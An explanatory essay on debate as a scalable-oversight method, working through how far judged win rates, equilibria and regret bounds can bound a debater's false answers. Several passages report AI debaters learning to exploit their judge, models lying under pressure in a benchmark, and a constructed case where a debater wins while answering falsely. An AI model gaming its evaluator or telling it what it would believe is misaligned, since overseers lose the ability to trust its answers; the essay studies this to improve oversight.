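# From bounds on a debater's win rate to bounds on its dishonesty

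## Debate training, win rates and what honesty means here

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a judge reads the argument and names a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge is a person or a model trained to predict a person's verdicts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of a field called scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work is beyond their supervisors' abilities.

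Debate is meant for tasks too hard for simpler ways of teaching. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do, and the system learns to imitate. For a harder one, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, but anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so people score the attempts and the system learns from the scores. On still harder tasks, scoring fails too, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the scorer to see. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the criticism would need its own critic, and so on. In debate, two systems continue this exchange until the point still in dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

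### One round, from question to reward

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A developer wants an AI system, A, to write a large pull request (a package of changes to a program's code). A second system, B, reviews it. B claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. A traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. B then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (code that somebody else wrote), claiming that the library does not behave as A assumed. A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation. The judge, who has read almost none of the code, can look up the version, and whoever is right about it wins.

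The winner then receives a reward of, say, +1 and the loser −1. A learning algorithm adjusts both systems to make the winning moves more likely, and the next round begins with a new question. Human time is expensive, so a model of the human judge would decide most rounds. After training, the developer can skip the debate and take the answer directly, in which case people rely on an answer that no judge has ruled on.

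In this example, A proposes and defends, and B attacks. The 2018 game is more symmetrical, since both debaters state an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because of the weather. The first debater says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alaska wins if the debate stops after the third statement, but Bali wins if it stops after the fourth. The judge's verdict is therefore trustworthy only if the debate ran until neither side could say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

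### What the 2018 proposal assumes

The argument depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

Their theoretical case for it comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose A claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The true count is 78,498. The judge doesn't want to check a million numbers, but A can be required to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to 78,500. At least one of these counts must be false. B identifies a false one, A splits that half again, and after about twenty splits the range contains a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and catches A's lie, having done only some addition and one small test.

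Irving and colleagues prove a general version. If the judge is any reasonably fast algorithm and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answers can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify once found. Most theorists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy for human judges, and it depends on the strong assumption that B knows which half of the range contains the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that the original proposal gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

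The 2018 paper contains one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. From six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. Honesty had a real advantage overall, but on some questions lying can be easier than refuting the lie. The liar won on about one image in nine, although both sides were searching for the best available move, and its wins clustered on particular confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

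A further assumption is that training produces honest debaters. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters playing as well as possible will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary self-play training gets close to such play. The MNIST experiment could not test this, because its debaters chose their moves by search and learned nothing. Irving and colleagues describe how training might fail. Both debaters could become honest and, because they no longer meet lies, forget how to refute them. One could then start lying again and win for a while. They treat it as a separate question whether play that is only near the best is still truthful, and they call their own hope that it is "far from a solid argument." Later results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that self-play training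 has improved judges' accuracy. It also reports that training debaters with a weaker AI judge has raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but that those debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Wins, losses and equilibria

Suppose A answers 1,000 new questions, debates each answer, and wins 950 times. Its *win rate* is 95%, and its *game loss*, the rate at which it loses before the judge, is 5%. Both figures come from the judge's verdicts alone. Now suppose someone who knows all the correct answers checks A's answers and finds 120 false. A's *wrong-answer rate* is 12%. Suppose A lost 30 of those 120 debates and won the other 90. These 90 are *false wins*, debates that A won while defending a false answer. Its other 20 losses came on true answers that the judge wrongly rejected.

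A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Debate is zero-sum if the winner receives +1 and the loser receives −1. With this scoring, A's average payoff over the 1,000 debates is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Some theoretical work measures game loss as the best possible payoff minus the average payoff, which here is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the judge can give A any number from −1 to 1, and B receives the negative of that number.

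An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper who each choose left or right by coin toss are in equilibrium if the kicker is equally good on both sides. Real training stops short of an equilibrium, so the theory uses an *approximate equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain more than some small amount α by changing strategy alone. With payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an α of 0.02 means that a debater who changed strategy would win at most one extra debate in every hundred, on average.

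That average can hide consistent losses on a rare kind of question. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the equilibrium is between whole policies, the trained systems' ways of playing every debate, and not between moves in a single debate. Suppose one kind of question makes up 1% of the total. A debater that loses every debate of that kind, when a better policy would win them all, gives up an average payoff of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the pair can still count as an approximate equilibrium with α = 0.02.

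In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to the strategy that does best given that a follower will see it and play the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to "always rock" loses every game, so the best commitment is an even random mix. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make A the leader and B the follower, and allow each a slack of α. They need this order because they construct B by repeatedly playing A against itself, which they can do only once A is fixed. As a result, they guarantee only that for each dishonest A some B wins, and that B may differ from one A to another. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is meant to achieve the stronger property of a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the opponent does.

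Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a player's *regret* as the expected payoff of the best policy in the same situation minus that of the policy the player follows. If A averages 0.80 against a certain opponent and the best policy would average 0.86, A's regret is 0.06. At an approximate equilibrium, each debater's regret against the other's current strategy is at most α. All of these quantities, including regret, concern payoffs, which the judge sets.

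### Honesty and correctness

In ordinary speech, an honest person says what he or she believes, which may be false. The AI literature similarly distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "honest" if it makes only statements it believes, and "truthful" if all, or almost all, of its statements are true. Friedl and colleagues make the definition of honesty exact by calling an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, given what it has observed.

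A statement can be honest but false, or dishonest but true. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. One day they wrongly report a player offside, and the referee believes them and makes an honest but false call. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of a true lie from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta believes that Gris is staying with his cousins, so he lies to mislead the guards and says that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. The lie turns out to be true, and the guards arrest Gris there.

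In both stories the speaker is wrong about the facts. On a yes-or-no question, an honest answer is correct exactly when the speaker's belief is true. So honesty and correctness coincide only where the debater knows the answer, or at least has the right answer as its best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for a system that has enough information to determine the answer and is capable enough to use it. Their first referee lacked the information. They add a second who has it, because his linesmen are never wrong, but who fails to use it. He has convinced himself that they take bribes, so he overrules a correct report.

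A test of a model's accuracy is a poor test of its honesty, because the two do not always rise together. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put language models in situations that gave them a reason to say something false, then asked neutral questions about the same facts to find out what the models believed. Across 27 models, more training computation was correlated with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and with less honesty under pressure (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier. Because the prompts were designed to provoke lies, the figures do not measure how often such models lie in normal use.

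Work on debate often treats honesty and correctness as the same thing, partly because a model's beliefs are hard to determine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined." Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch an argument that a debate-trained system is safe, and stipulate that honesty means giving correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if, at every equilibrium, A answers almost all questions correctly. Under this standard, the referee's honest mistake counts against him and Ibbieta's lie passes. Somebody about to act on the answers can reasonably accept that and measure the wrong-answer rate. But that rate misses some ways of misleading. Holland,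 Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win with a correct answer and still use its choice and framing of claims to influence what else the judge comes to believe.

The reward, however, depends on the judge's opinion of the answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible under that evaluator will say what the evaluator would believe, even where its own best guess differs. Their theorem covers an evaluator who grades answers directly. Debate is meant to reduce the judge's predictable mistakes, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the remaining ones to be harmless.

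Training thus produces a record of verdicts, which can be used to bound statistically how often A will lose on new questions of the same kind. In the example above, the bound would concern the 50 debates that A lost, but A gave 120 false answers and won 90 of those debates. What must be true of the debaters, the protocol, the judge and the questions for a bound on A's losses to also bound its false answers?

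## What a sample of judged debates can bound

Suppose training is over and a developer wants to know how often the judge will rule against A in debates with B. The developer draws n new questions at random, has the two systems debate each one, and counts A's losses. The sampled questions may, by luck, be easier or harder for A than questions in general. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds how far A's loss rate in the sample is likely to be from its loss rate on questions in general.

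The inequality concerns the average of n independent measurements, each of which must fall within a fixed range of width c. For any small failure probability δ, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

|sample average − expected value| ≤ c × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If a loss counts as 1 and a win as 0, then c = 1. In the running example, A lost 50 of its 1,000 debates, or 5%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so the margin is √(3.69/2000), or about 4.3 percentage points. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that A will lose at most 9.3% of debates on new questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many debates. If A had lost 500 of 10,000 debates, the margin would be 1.4 percentage points and the upper bound 6.4%.

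This bound holds for any debaters, including neural networks of any size and debaters that play badly. But the questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as future questions, and the debaters and the judge must not change. The debaters also must not have trained on the sampled questions. Training selects whatever wins on the training questions, so the win rate on them will tend to be too high. If a model of the human judge gives the verdicts, the bound applies to that model's verdicts and not to a person's.

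### Wins and truth in one table

The 1,000 debates in the example fall into four groups:

| | A wins | A loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is true | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| A's answer is false | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Somebody who has the verdicts but no answer key sees only the bottom row. Any way of dividing the 950 wins and the 50 losses between true and false answers fits that row equally well:

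| Wrong-answer rate | True, won | True, lost | False, won | False, lost | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 12% | 860 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 110 |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 950 | 50 | 950 |

A has a 95% win rate in every row, so more debates would not help tell the rows apart. A million debates would let us estimate A's loss rate to within 0.14 percentage points, but its wrong-answer rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The rows differ in how often the judge is wrong, which we can't learn from verdicts alone.

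*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its mathematical model of debate training. After each round the debaters receive the judge's verdict, but the environment records the true answer without ever revealing it. The model separately counts the proposing debater's lost debates and its mistaken answers.

A simple inequality connects the two. Every false answer either loses its debate or wins it, so

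wrong-answer rate = rate of false answers that lose + false-win rate.

The false answers that lose are only some of A's losses, so their rate can't exceed A's loss rate. Therefore

wrong-answer rate ≤ loss rate + false-win rate.

In the example, this gives 12% ≤ 5% + 9%. The two points of slack come from the 20 debates that A lost while defending a true answer.

The inequality holds for any two debaters, however they were trained and whether or not they are at equilibrium. Applying it requires truth labels, because counting false wins means knowing which winning answers are false. A developer who has such labels hardly needs the inequality. With all 1,000 answers labelled, the developer can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the 120 false ones, which gives an upper bound of 16.3% on the wrong-answer rate. Using the verdicts instead would only save the developer from checking the 50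 answers that lost.

The inequality is more useful for questions without labels, because it isolates the one quantity that the developer must bound by other means. Each false win is a judge error on a debate that these two debaters produced, so a good record on other debates is weak evidence that false wins will be rare. Suppose a judge decides 98% of debates between human experts correctly. Training rewards A every time it wins with a false answer, so A will learn to produce debates like the other 2% if it can find them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate training with an AI judge, describes exploitation of the judge as the default outcome with current models and protocols, unless the developer restricts the debaters in some way.

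Labels from questions that people can check also don't bound A's false-win rate on questions they can't check. A's false-win rate could be 1% on school mathematics and 30% on research mathematics, and no sample of school problems, however large, would reveal the difference. Whether anyone can bound the judge's errors without labels depends on the judge and the protocol, not on sampling theory.

### Why self-play gives a win rate of 50%

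In the symmetric version of debate, both sides state an answer and a developer can train one model against a copy of itself. The model's win rate is then 50% whatever it does, because it plays both sides and every debate has one winner and one loser. *Best Response Shaping* (2024), a paper on training agents for games, proves that a policy playing itself in a symmetric game earns the same expected return on each side. If the game is also zero-sum, the two returns sum to zero, so each must be zero. Any advantage from speaking last cancels out, because the model speaks last in one seat and first in the other.

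If two copies of a model that always tells the truth debate 1,000 questions, they produce 1,000 wins and 1,000 losses, all with true answers. Two copies of a model that always lies would produce the same counts with false answers. The false-win inequality is correct in both cases but is of little use for the honest model. That model's wrong-answer rate is zero, but the inequality allows a rate of up to 50% because half of its results are losses.

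The win rate does vary against a separate opponent, but it measures only relative strength. A can win 95% of debates because it is usually right, or because B is poorly trained. Sometimes even relative strength is hard to define. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) observes that self-play produces steadily stronger players if the game is roughly transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion also beats those whom the champion beat. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since every strategy beats one rival and loses to another, so a player can keep beating its latest opponent forever without improving.

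For these reasons, theoretical work on debate relies on equilibrium, which concerns how much either debater could gain by playing differently. This gain is harder to estimate from a sample, because a claim about equilibrium compares the trained pair with pairs that never took part in training. The developer therefore needs a bound that holds for all possible pairs simultaneously.

### Bounding every pair at once

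Suppose A has a finite number of possible strategies, |A|, and B has |B|. A strategy here is a complete way of playing, such as one particular setting of a neural network. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so c = 2. For a single pair of strategies, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the sample average misses the expected payoff by more than t at no more than

2 × exp(−nt²/2).

There are |A| × |B| pairs, and any of them might miss. The probability that at least one does so is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. So the probability of any miss is at most

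2 × |A| × |B| × exp(−nt²/2).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the sampling error

τ = √( 2 ln(2|A||B|/δ) / n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within τ of the expected payoff for every pair at the same time. The bound therefore holds for the pair that training chose, even though training chose it because it did well on the sample.

The margin depends on the number of pairs only through its logarithm. With 1,000 strategies for each debater, 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin on the payoff would be 0.027 for one pair fixed in advance and 0.059, only about twice as much, for all one million pairs together. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for studying games by simulation, gives the same relation as a required sample size, which here is n = 2 ln(2|A||B|/δ)/τ². Reducing the margin τ to 0.01 for all pairs in this example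 would take about 350,000 questions.

Now suppose that the trained pair (a, b) is an α-equilibrium on the sample, so that neither debater could have raised its average payoff on those n questions by more than α. Let a′ be any other strategy for A. Its expected payoff on new questions is at most τ above its sample average. That sample average is at most α above the sample average of a, which is itself at most τ above the expected payoff of a. Adding these up,

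expected payoff of a′ against b ≤ expected payoff of a against b + α + 2τ.

The same argument applies to B, so the pair is an (α + 2τ)-equilibrium on new questions. The sampling error counts twice because luck may have made the trained strategy look better than it is and the alternative look worse. If α is 0.02 and τ is 0.059, the total is 0.138, so a debater that switched to its best alternative might win up to seven more debates in every hundred, compared with up to one if there were no sampling error.

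In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove both results for games in general, including those with more than two players. The results also hold for mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random among several ways of playing. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so the error in its estimate can't exceed the largest error among the parts. In experiments on randomly generated games, their estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted, as expected, since the bound allows for the worst case.

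The theorem takes α as given. To measure it in the example, a developer would need about 20 million judged debates, playing every alternative for A against b and every alternative for B against a on all 10,000 questions. Nobody can try every alternative for neural networks, so developers usually train a new challenger against one of the debaters and measure how much it gains. If the challenger gains 0.10, then α is at least 0.10, but a better challenger may exist even if this one gains nothing.

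### What replaces the class size for neural networks

A neural network with four billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings. The class is finite, so the formula applies, but even the logarithm of its size is enormous. For two such debaters, reducing τ to 0.1 would take about 18 trillion sampled questions. With any realistic sample, τ exceeds 2, the whole range of the payoffs. Statisticians call such a bound *vacuous*, because it is true of every system.

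Instead of counting the strategies in the class, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues measure how flexible the class is, using the Rademacher average. The developer attaches a random plus or minus sign to each question, then looks for the pair of strategies whose payoffs best match the signs. If even the best match is poor, the class is not flexible enough to fit random noise, and the sample averages are trustworthy. This bound can be far tighter than the union bound when many strategies behave alike. By their calculation, though, at a failure probability of 10%, the version computed from the sample can be tighter only once a game has about 50 million payoffs to estimate. It also requires a search over all the strategies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

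The union bound above divides the failure probability δ equally among the strategies. Another option is to give larger shares to strategies with shorter descriptions, so that one with a C-bit description gets roughly δ/2^C. The shares still add up to no more than δ. In the formula, the logarithm of the class size becomes C × ln 2, where C is the compressed size of the model that training produced. If training starts from a public model that was fixed in advance, C needs to cover only the changes.

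*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to language models, using a form of training in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code. Zhu, Alur and Kang start with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and train a "teacher" by a standard method. They then use the teacher's token-by-token feedback to train a "student" with very few adjustable numbers, and round those numbers to five possible values. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the student's final size, so the teacher can be arbitrarily complex.

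For mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues can guarantee is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but still above the untrained model's accuracy. The student keeps only 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guarantee also requires the compression. With ordinary LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the network, the same bound on the four-billion-parameter model was vacuous at every level of rounding.

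Such a bound is informative only if the model learns very little. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had 456,285 training questions, and the part of the gap due to sampling questions was 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to an update of about one kilobyte. If two debaters' updates were compressed to that size and trained on as many questions, the formula would give a τ of about 0.22, because payoffs in debate have twice the range and the bound has to cover two updates. The slack α + 2τ would then be at least 0.44, or 22 extra wins in every hundred debates. This would cover only rival strategies that are just as compressible, and a more complex one might gain more.

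The theorem also requires that the model's environment not change over time. A frozen opponent and judge would meet this condition, but an opponent that is still learning would not. New questions must also come from the training distribution. If the developer has a fresh labelled sample from a different distribution, the bound needs no complexity term, only a Hoeffding term, as with the finished pair of debaters above. So a developer who wants only the win rate of a finished pair should set some questions aside. The bounds with a complexity term are for claims about what other strategies would have earned.

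Zhu and colleagues also have the advantage that their reward comes from checking the answer, so a bound on reward is a bound on accuracy. The same theorem applied to a debate judge would bound only the judge's verdicts.

### What no-regret learning adds

So far we have assumed that training achieves some α, without saying how. No-regret learning offers a way to make α small. A player's *external regret* after T rounds is the total that the best single action in hindsight would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the player's own total. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

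In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides leads to an approximate equilibrium. Suppose A's average regret is 0.03 and B's is 0.02. Then the best fixed strategy against B's average play would earn A at most 0.03 more per round than A actually earned, and the best fixed strategy against A's average play would reduce A's actual payoff by at most 0.02 per round. A's best possible payoff against B's average strategy is therefore at most 0.05 higher than the payoff A's own average strategy guarantees. The payoff when both play their average strategies lies between these two values, so neither player can gain more than 0.05 by switching, and α is at most 0.05.

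Standard methods for playing games look at every action in every round. This is impractical in debate, unlike in ordinary games, because an action is a text and there are 2 to the power of n possible texts of n bits. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the player can consult an *oracle*, a procedure that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The intended oracle is a capable AI model. Earlier work had shown that an efficient player with an exact oracle may still suffer regret proportional to √N, where N is the number of actions. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret falls to the order of √(T ln N), where T is the number of rounds. The noise keeps the player from switching completely to a new reply after every small change in its opponent's record.

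For texts of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693. Leaving out the constant factor, average regret would fall to 0.01 after about seven million rounds, far fewer than N, which has 302 digits. The result depends on the oracle, and Chen and colleagues count each call to it as one step. But finding the best reply among all possible texts is most of the difficulty of debating well, and a real language model is not guaranteed to find it.

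Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 100 reading-comprehension questions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, played both debaters and the judge. The debaters could see the passage and the judge could not. After each of up to five rounds, the judge reported how likely it thought each answer was. When they added noise to the scores that the debaters saw and made the debaters' choice of words more random, the judge picked the right answer more often than without noise (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). They tried three kinds of noise, and this result would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. No training took place, and one debater always had the right answer to defend, so the experiment doesn't test whether debaters who are free to choose will choose the truth.

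*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) starts from the observation that most possible texts are useless in a debate. In its model, an unknown set of r actions earns more than the rest whatever the opponent does. The paper's method gradually discovers this set while keeping external regret on the order of √(T log N) in every game. If the set exists, the method also keeps *swap regret* on the order of √(T r³ log r), which doesn't depend on N. Swap regret compares the player with stricter alternatives of the form "every time I said this, I should have said that".

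Low swap regret matters most in games where the players' interests partly coincide. Chen and colleagues point out that low external regret is enough for equilibrium in a zero-sum game, so the stronger guarantee of low swap regret adds little to standard debate. Buzaglo and colleagues use debate mainly as motivation and suggest thinking of the hidden set as the grammatical sentences. But they define the set only in terms of reward, so if the judge reliably accepted a certain family of false arguments, those arguments could make up the hidden set, and the method would find them just as efficiently.

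All these guarantees concern average play over the whole run, and the last model may behave differently. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might go through long phases of rock, then paper, then scissors. Its average strategy is an even mix, which is the equilibrium, but if training stops during a scissors phase, the final player loses every game to rock. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training language models through games, notes that policies trained with the usual no-regret methods may cycle around the equilibrium in this way. The convergence theorem in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also covers a mixture of all the models from the run. To use such a guarantee, a developer would have to keep every saved version and pick one at random for each question.

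Some methods do bring the final model to equilibrium, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) presents one designed for language models. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that a popular method whose last model does converge can take arbitrarily long to do so, even in two-player zero-sum games. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably reaches equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess. Debate resembles these games in that both debaters see every statement, but Irving and colleagues warn that models of limited capacity can make a perfect-information game behave like one with hidden information, where self-play may cycle.

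Even if the final model were at an exact equilibrium, that equilibrium would be defined by the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues take the idea that optimal play is truthful from the original debate proposal. Lechner and colleagues point out that both their paper and that of Buzaglo and colleagues assume the equilibrium answer is correct. Both papers also use a fixed table of payoffs, so the debaters never have to work out from verdicts on new questions what the judge accepts. Showing that equilibrium answers are correct requires a separate theorem about the protocol, of the kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove. To see why, suppose that the judge always sides with the longer statement. Both debaters learn to fill all the space they have, their regret goes to zero, and the verdicts on a large sample predict the verdicts on new questions almost perfectly. Their answers could still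 be true or false, since neither debater would gain by changing them.

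## A case in which the debater almost never loses and is often wrong

A debater can win with a false answer because the judge rewards the wrong thing, such as length, or because the opponent doesn't object. Lechner and colleagues construct a small debate in which the opponent, B, could always stop a false answer from winning. Over 1,000 rounds, debater A's expected number of losses is still at most 1.5, and its expected number of false answers is at least 250.

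### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues assume that debaters have to learn how the judge will rule, whereas most theoretical work on debate assumes they already know. Each round starts with a question whose answer is 0 or 1. Debater A proposes an answer, then A and debater B take turns giving arguments. The judge applies a fixed rule to the question and the arguments, and rules for 0 or 1. A wins if the ruling matches its answer. The debaters see the ruling but never the true answer. The next round uses either a new question or the same one.

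At the start, the debaters know only that the judge's rule is on a list of possible rules. Every rule on the list is *valid*, meaning that for each question there is exactly one answer that A can defend against anything B might say. In the model, that answer is the true one. So if the debaters knew the judge's rule, they could work out every answer.

A valid judge can still rule for a false answer in a particular debate, because validity only means that B had some way to prevent it. The model therefore includes two of the assumptions that debate needs, namely that the protocol favours truth and that the judge applies it without error (the paper also has results on faulty verdicts). How well the debaters play remains uncertain.

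### Four possible judges

In the example, the debaters face the same question in every round. A gives an answer and one argument, which is also either 0 or 1, and B replies with 0 or 1. One of A's two arguments is decisive: if A uses it, the judge rules for the true answer whatever B replies. The other argument is like a bare assertion. If A uses it, the judge rules for whichever answer B's reply names, so B can either concede A's answer or contradict it. There are four possible judges:

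| True answer | Decisive argument | Ruling if A argues 0 | Ruling if A argues 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | B's reply |
| 0 | 1 | B's reply | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B's reply |
| 1 | 1 | B's reply | 1 |

A has four combinations of answer and argument to choose from. It picks one at random and keeps it as long as it wins. After a loss, it discards that combination and picks another at random from those left.

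Suppose first that B always contradicts A. Then A loses once with each bad combination it tries, and it stops losing when it reaches the true answer with the decisive argument. That combination is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so A loses (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 times on average, however many rounds follow. No strategy for A has a better worst case.

Now suppose that B always concedes. Let the true answer be 1 and the decisive argument 0, and suppose A starts with answer 0 and argument 1. The third row of the table applies, so the judge follows B's reply. B concedes by replying 0, so the judge rules for 0 and A wins. If B had replied 1, A would have lost and discarded its false answer. Since A changes only after a loss, it gives the same answer and argument in the second round, and B concedes again. This repeats in every round, so A gives 1,000 false answers without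 losing.

A starts this way with probability 1/4, which gives the 250 expected false answers in the theorem. The exact figure is higher. A also has a 1/4 chance of starting with the false answer and the decisive argument. It then loses the first round and picks from the three remaining combinations, one of which is the false answer that B will concede forever. Adding this in, A expects

1/4 × 1,000 + 1/4 × (1 + 1/3 × 999) = 333.5

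wrong answers and only 0.25 losses.

In any single run, A's answers are either all true or all false. Three of the four possible starts give A a perfect record of 1,000 wins. In one of those three runs every answer is false, but the record of verdicts is the same as in the other two.

### Counting the debates that B could have won

A's losses don't bound its wrong answers in this case. Lechner and colleagues prove a bound that adds a measure of how badly B played to A's losses.

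A round is *irrefutable* if A gives the true answer and argues for it so well that no reply could change the ruling. Over T rounds, let U be the number of irrefutable rounds, L_A and L_B the numbers of rounds that A and B lose, and M the number of wrong answers.

B loses every irrefutable round whatever it does, but it could win all the others if it knew the judge's rule. The fewest losses it could have had is therefore U, the number of irrefutable rounds, and its regret is L_B − U. A could win every round if it knew the rule, so A's regret is L_A. This standard is stricter than the external regret of no-regret learning, because it compares the player with one who can choose the best move separately in each round.

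The claim is that M ≤ A's regret + B's regret, and the proof takes two steps. In an irrefutable round A's answer is true by definition, so wrong answers can occur only in the other rounds:

M ≤ T − U.

Every round has exactly one loser, so T = L_A + L_B. Substituting this for T gives

M ≤ L_A + (L_B − U) = A's regret + B's regret.

The result holds for any debaters and any sequence of questions, provided that the judge is valid and makes no errors. It resembles the earlier inequality, in which the wrong-answer rate is at most the loss rate plus the false-win rate. B's regret is the number of debates that B lost but could have won. This includes every false win, because a valid judge always leaves B a way to defeat a false answer. It also includes debates that A won with a true answer but a weak argument. The result is therefore looser than the earlier inequality, but it depends on B's skill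 (which lost debates it could have won) rather than on the truth of A's winning answers.

With a B that always concedes, the quantities depend on where A starts:

| A's first combination | A's losses | Irrefutable rounds | B's regret | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, decisive argument | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| True answer, other argument | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| False answer, other argument | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
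| False answer, decisive argument (averages) | 1 | 333 | 666 | 334 |

The bound is exact in the first and third rows. In the second row, it allows 1,000 wrong answers although there are none, because B missed 1,000 chances to beat A when A was telling the truth.

### Whether anyone can observe B's regret

A developer can count A's losses and B's losses, but not the irrefutable rounds, because identifying them requires knowing how the judge would have ruled on every reply that B did not make. In the example, B has only one other reply, so the developer can check a round by rerunning it with that reply and getting one extra ruling. With replies of realistic length, there are far too many alternatives to rerun.

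As with α, the practical substitute is to freeze A and train a challenger to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this for board and card games. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary learning problem, and its winnings show how exploitable the fixed player is. The paper first tested the method on games small enough to compute the best possible opponent exactly. Against a trained agent, the learned opponent won 97% of the possible amount in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game.

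In a much larger poker game, the fixed players were so simple that the best possible result against them could still be calculated. The learned opponent did nearly as well as possible against a player that acts at random. Against a player that always calls, it won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33 big blinds per game, or 69%. So a learned opponent can miss almost a third of the available winnings even against a player that follows a one-line rule.

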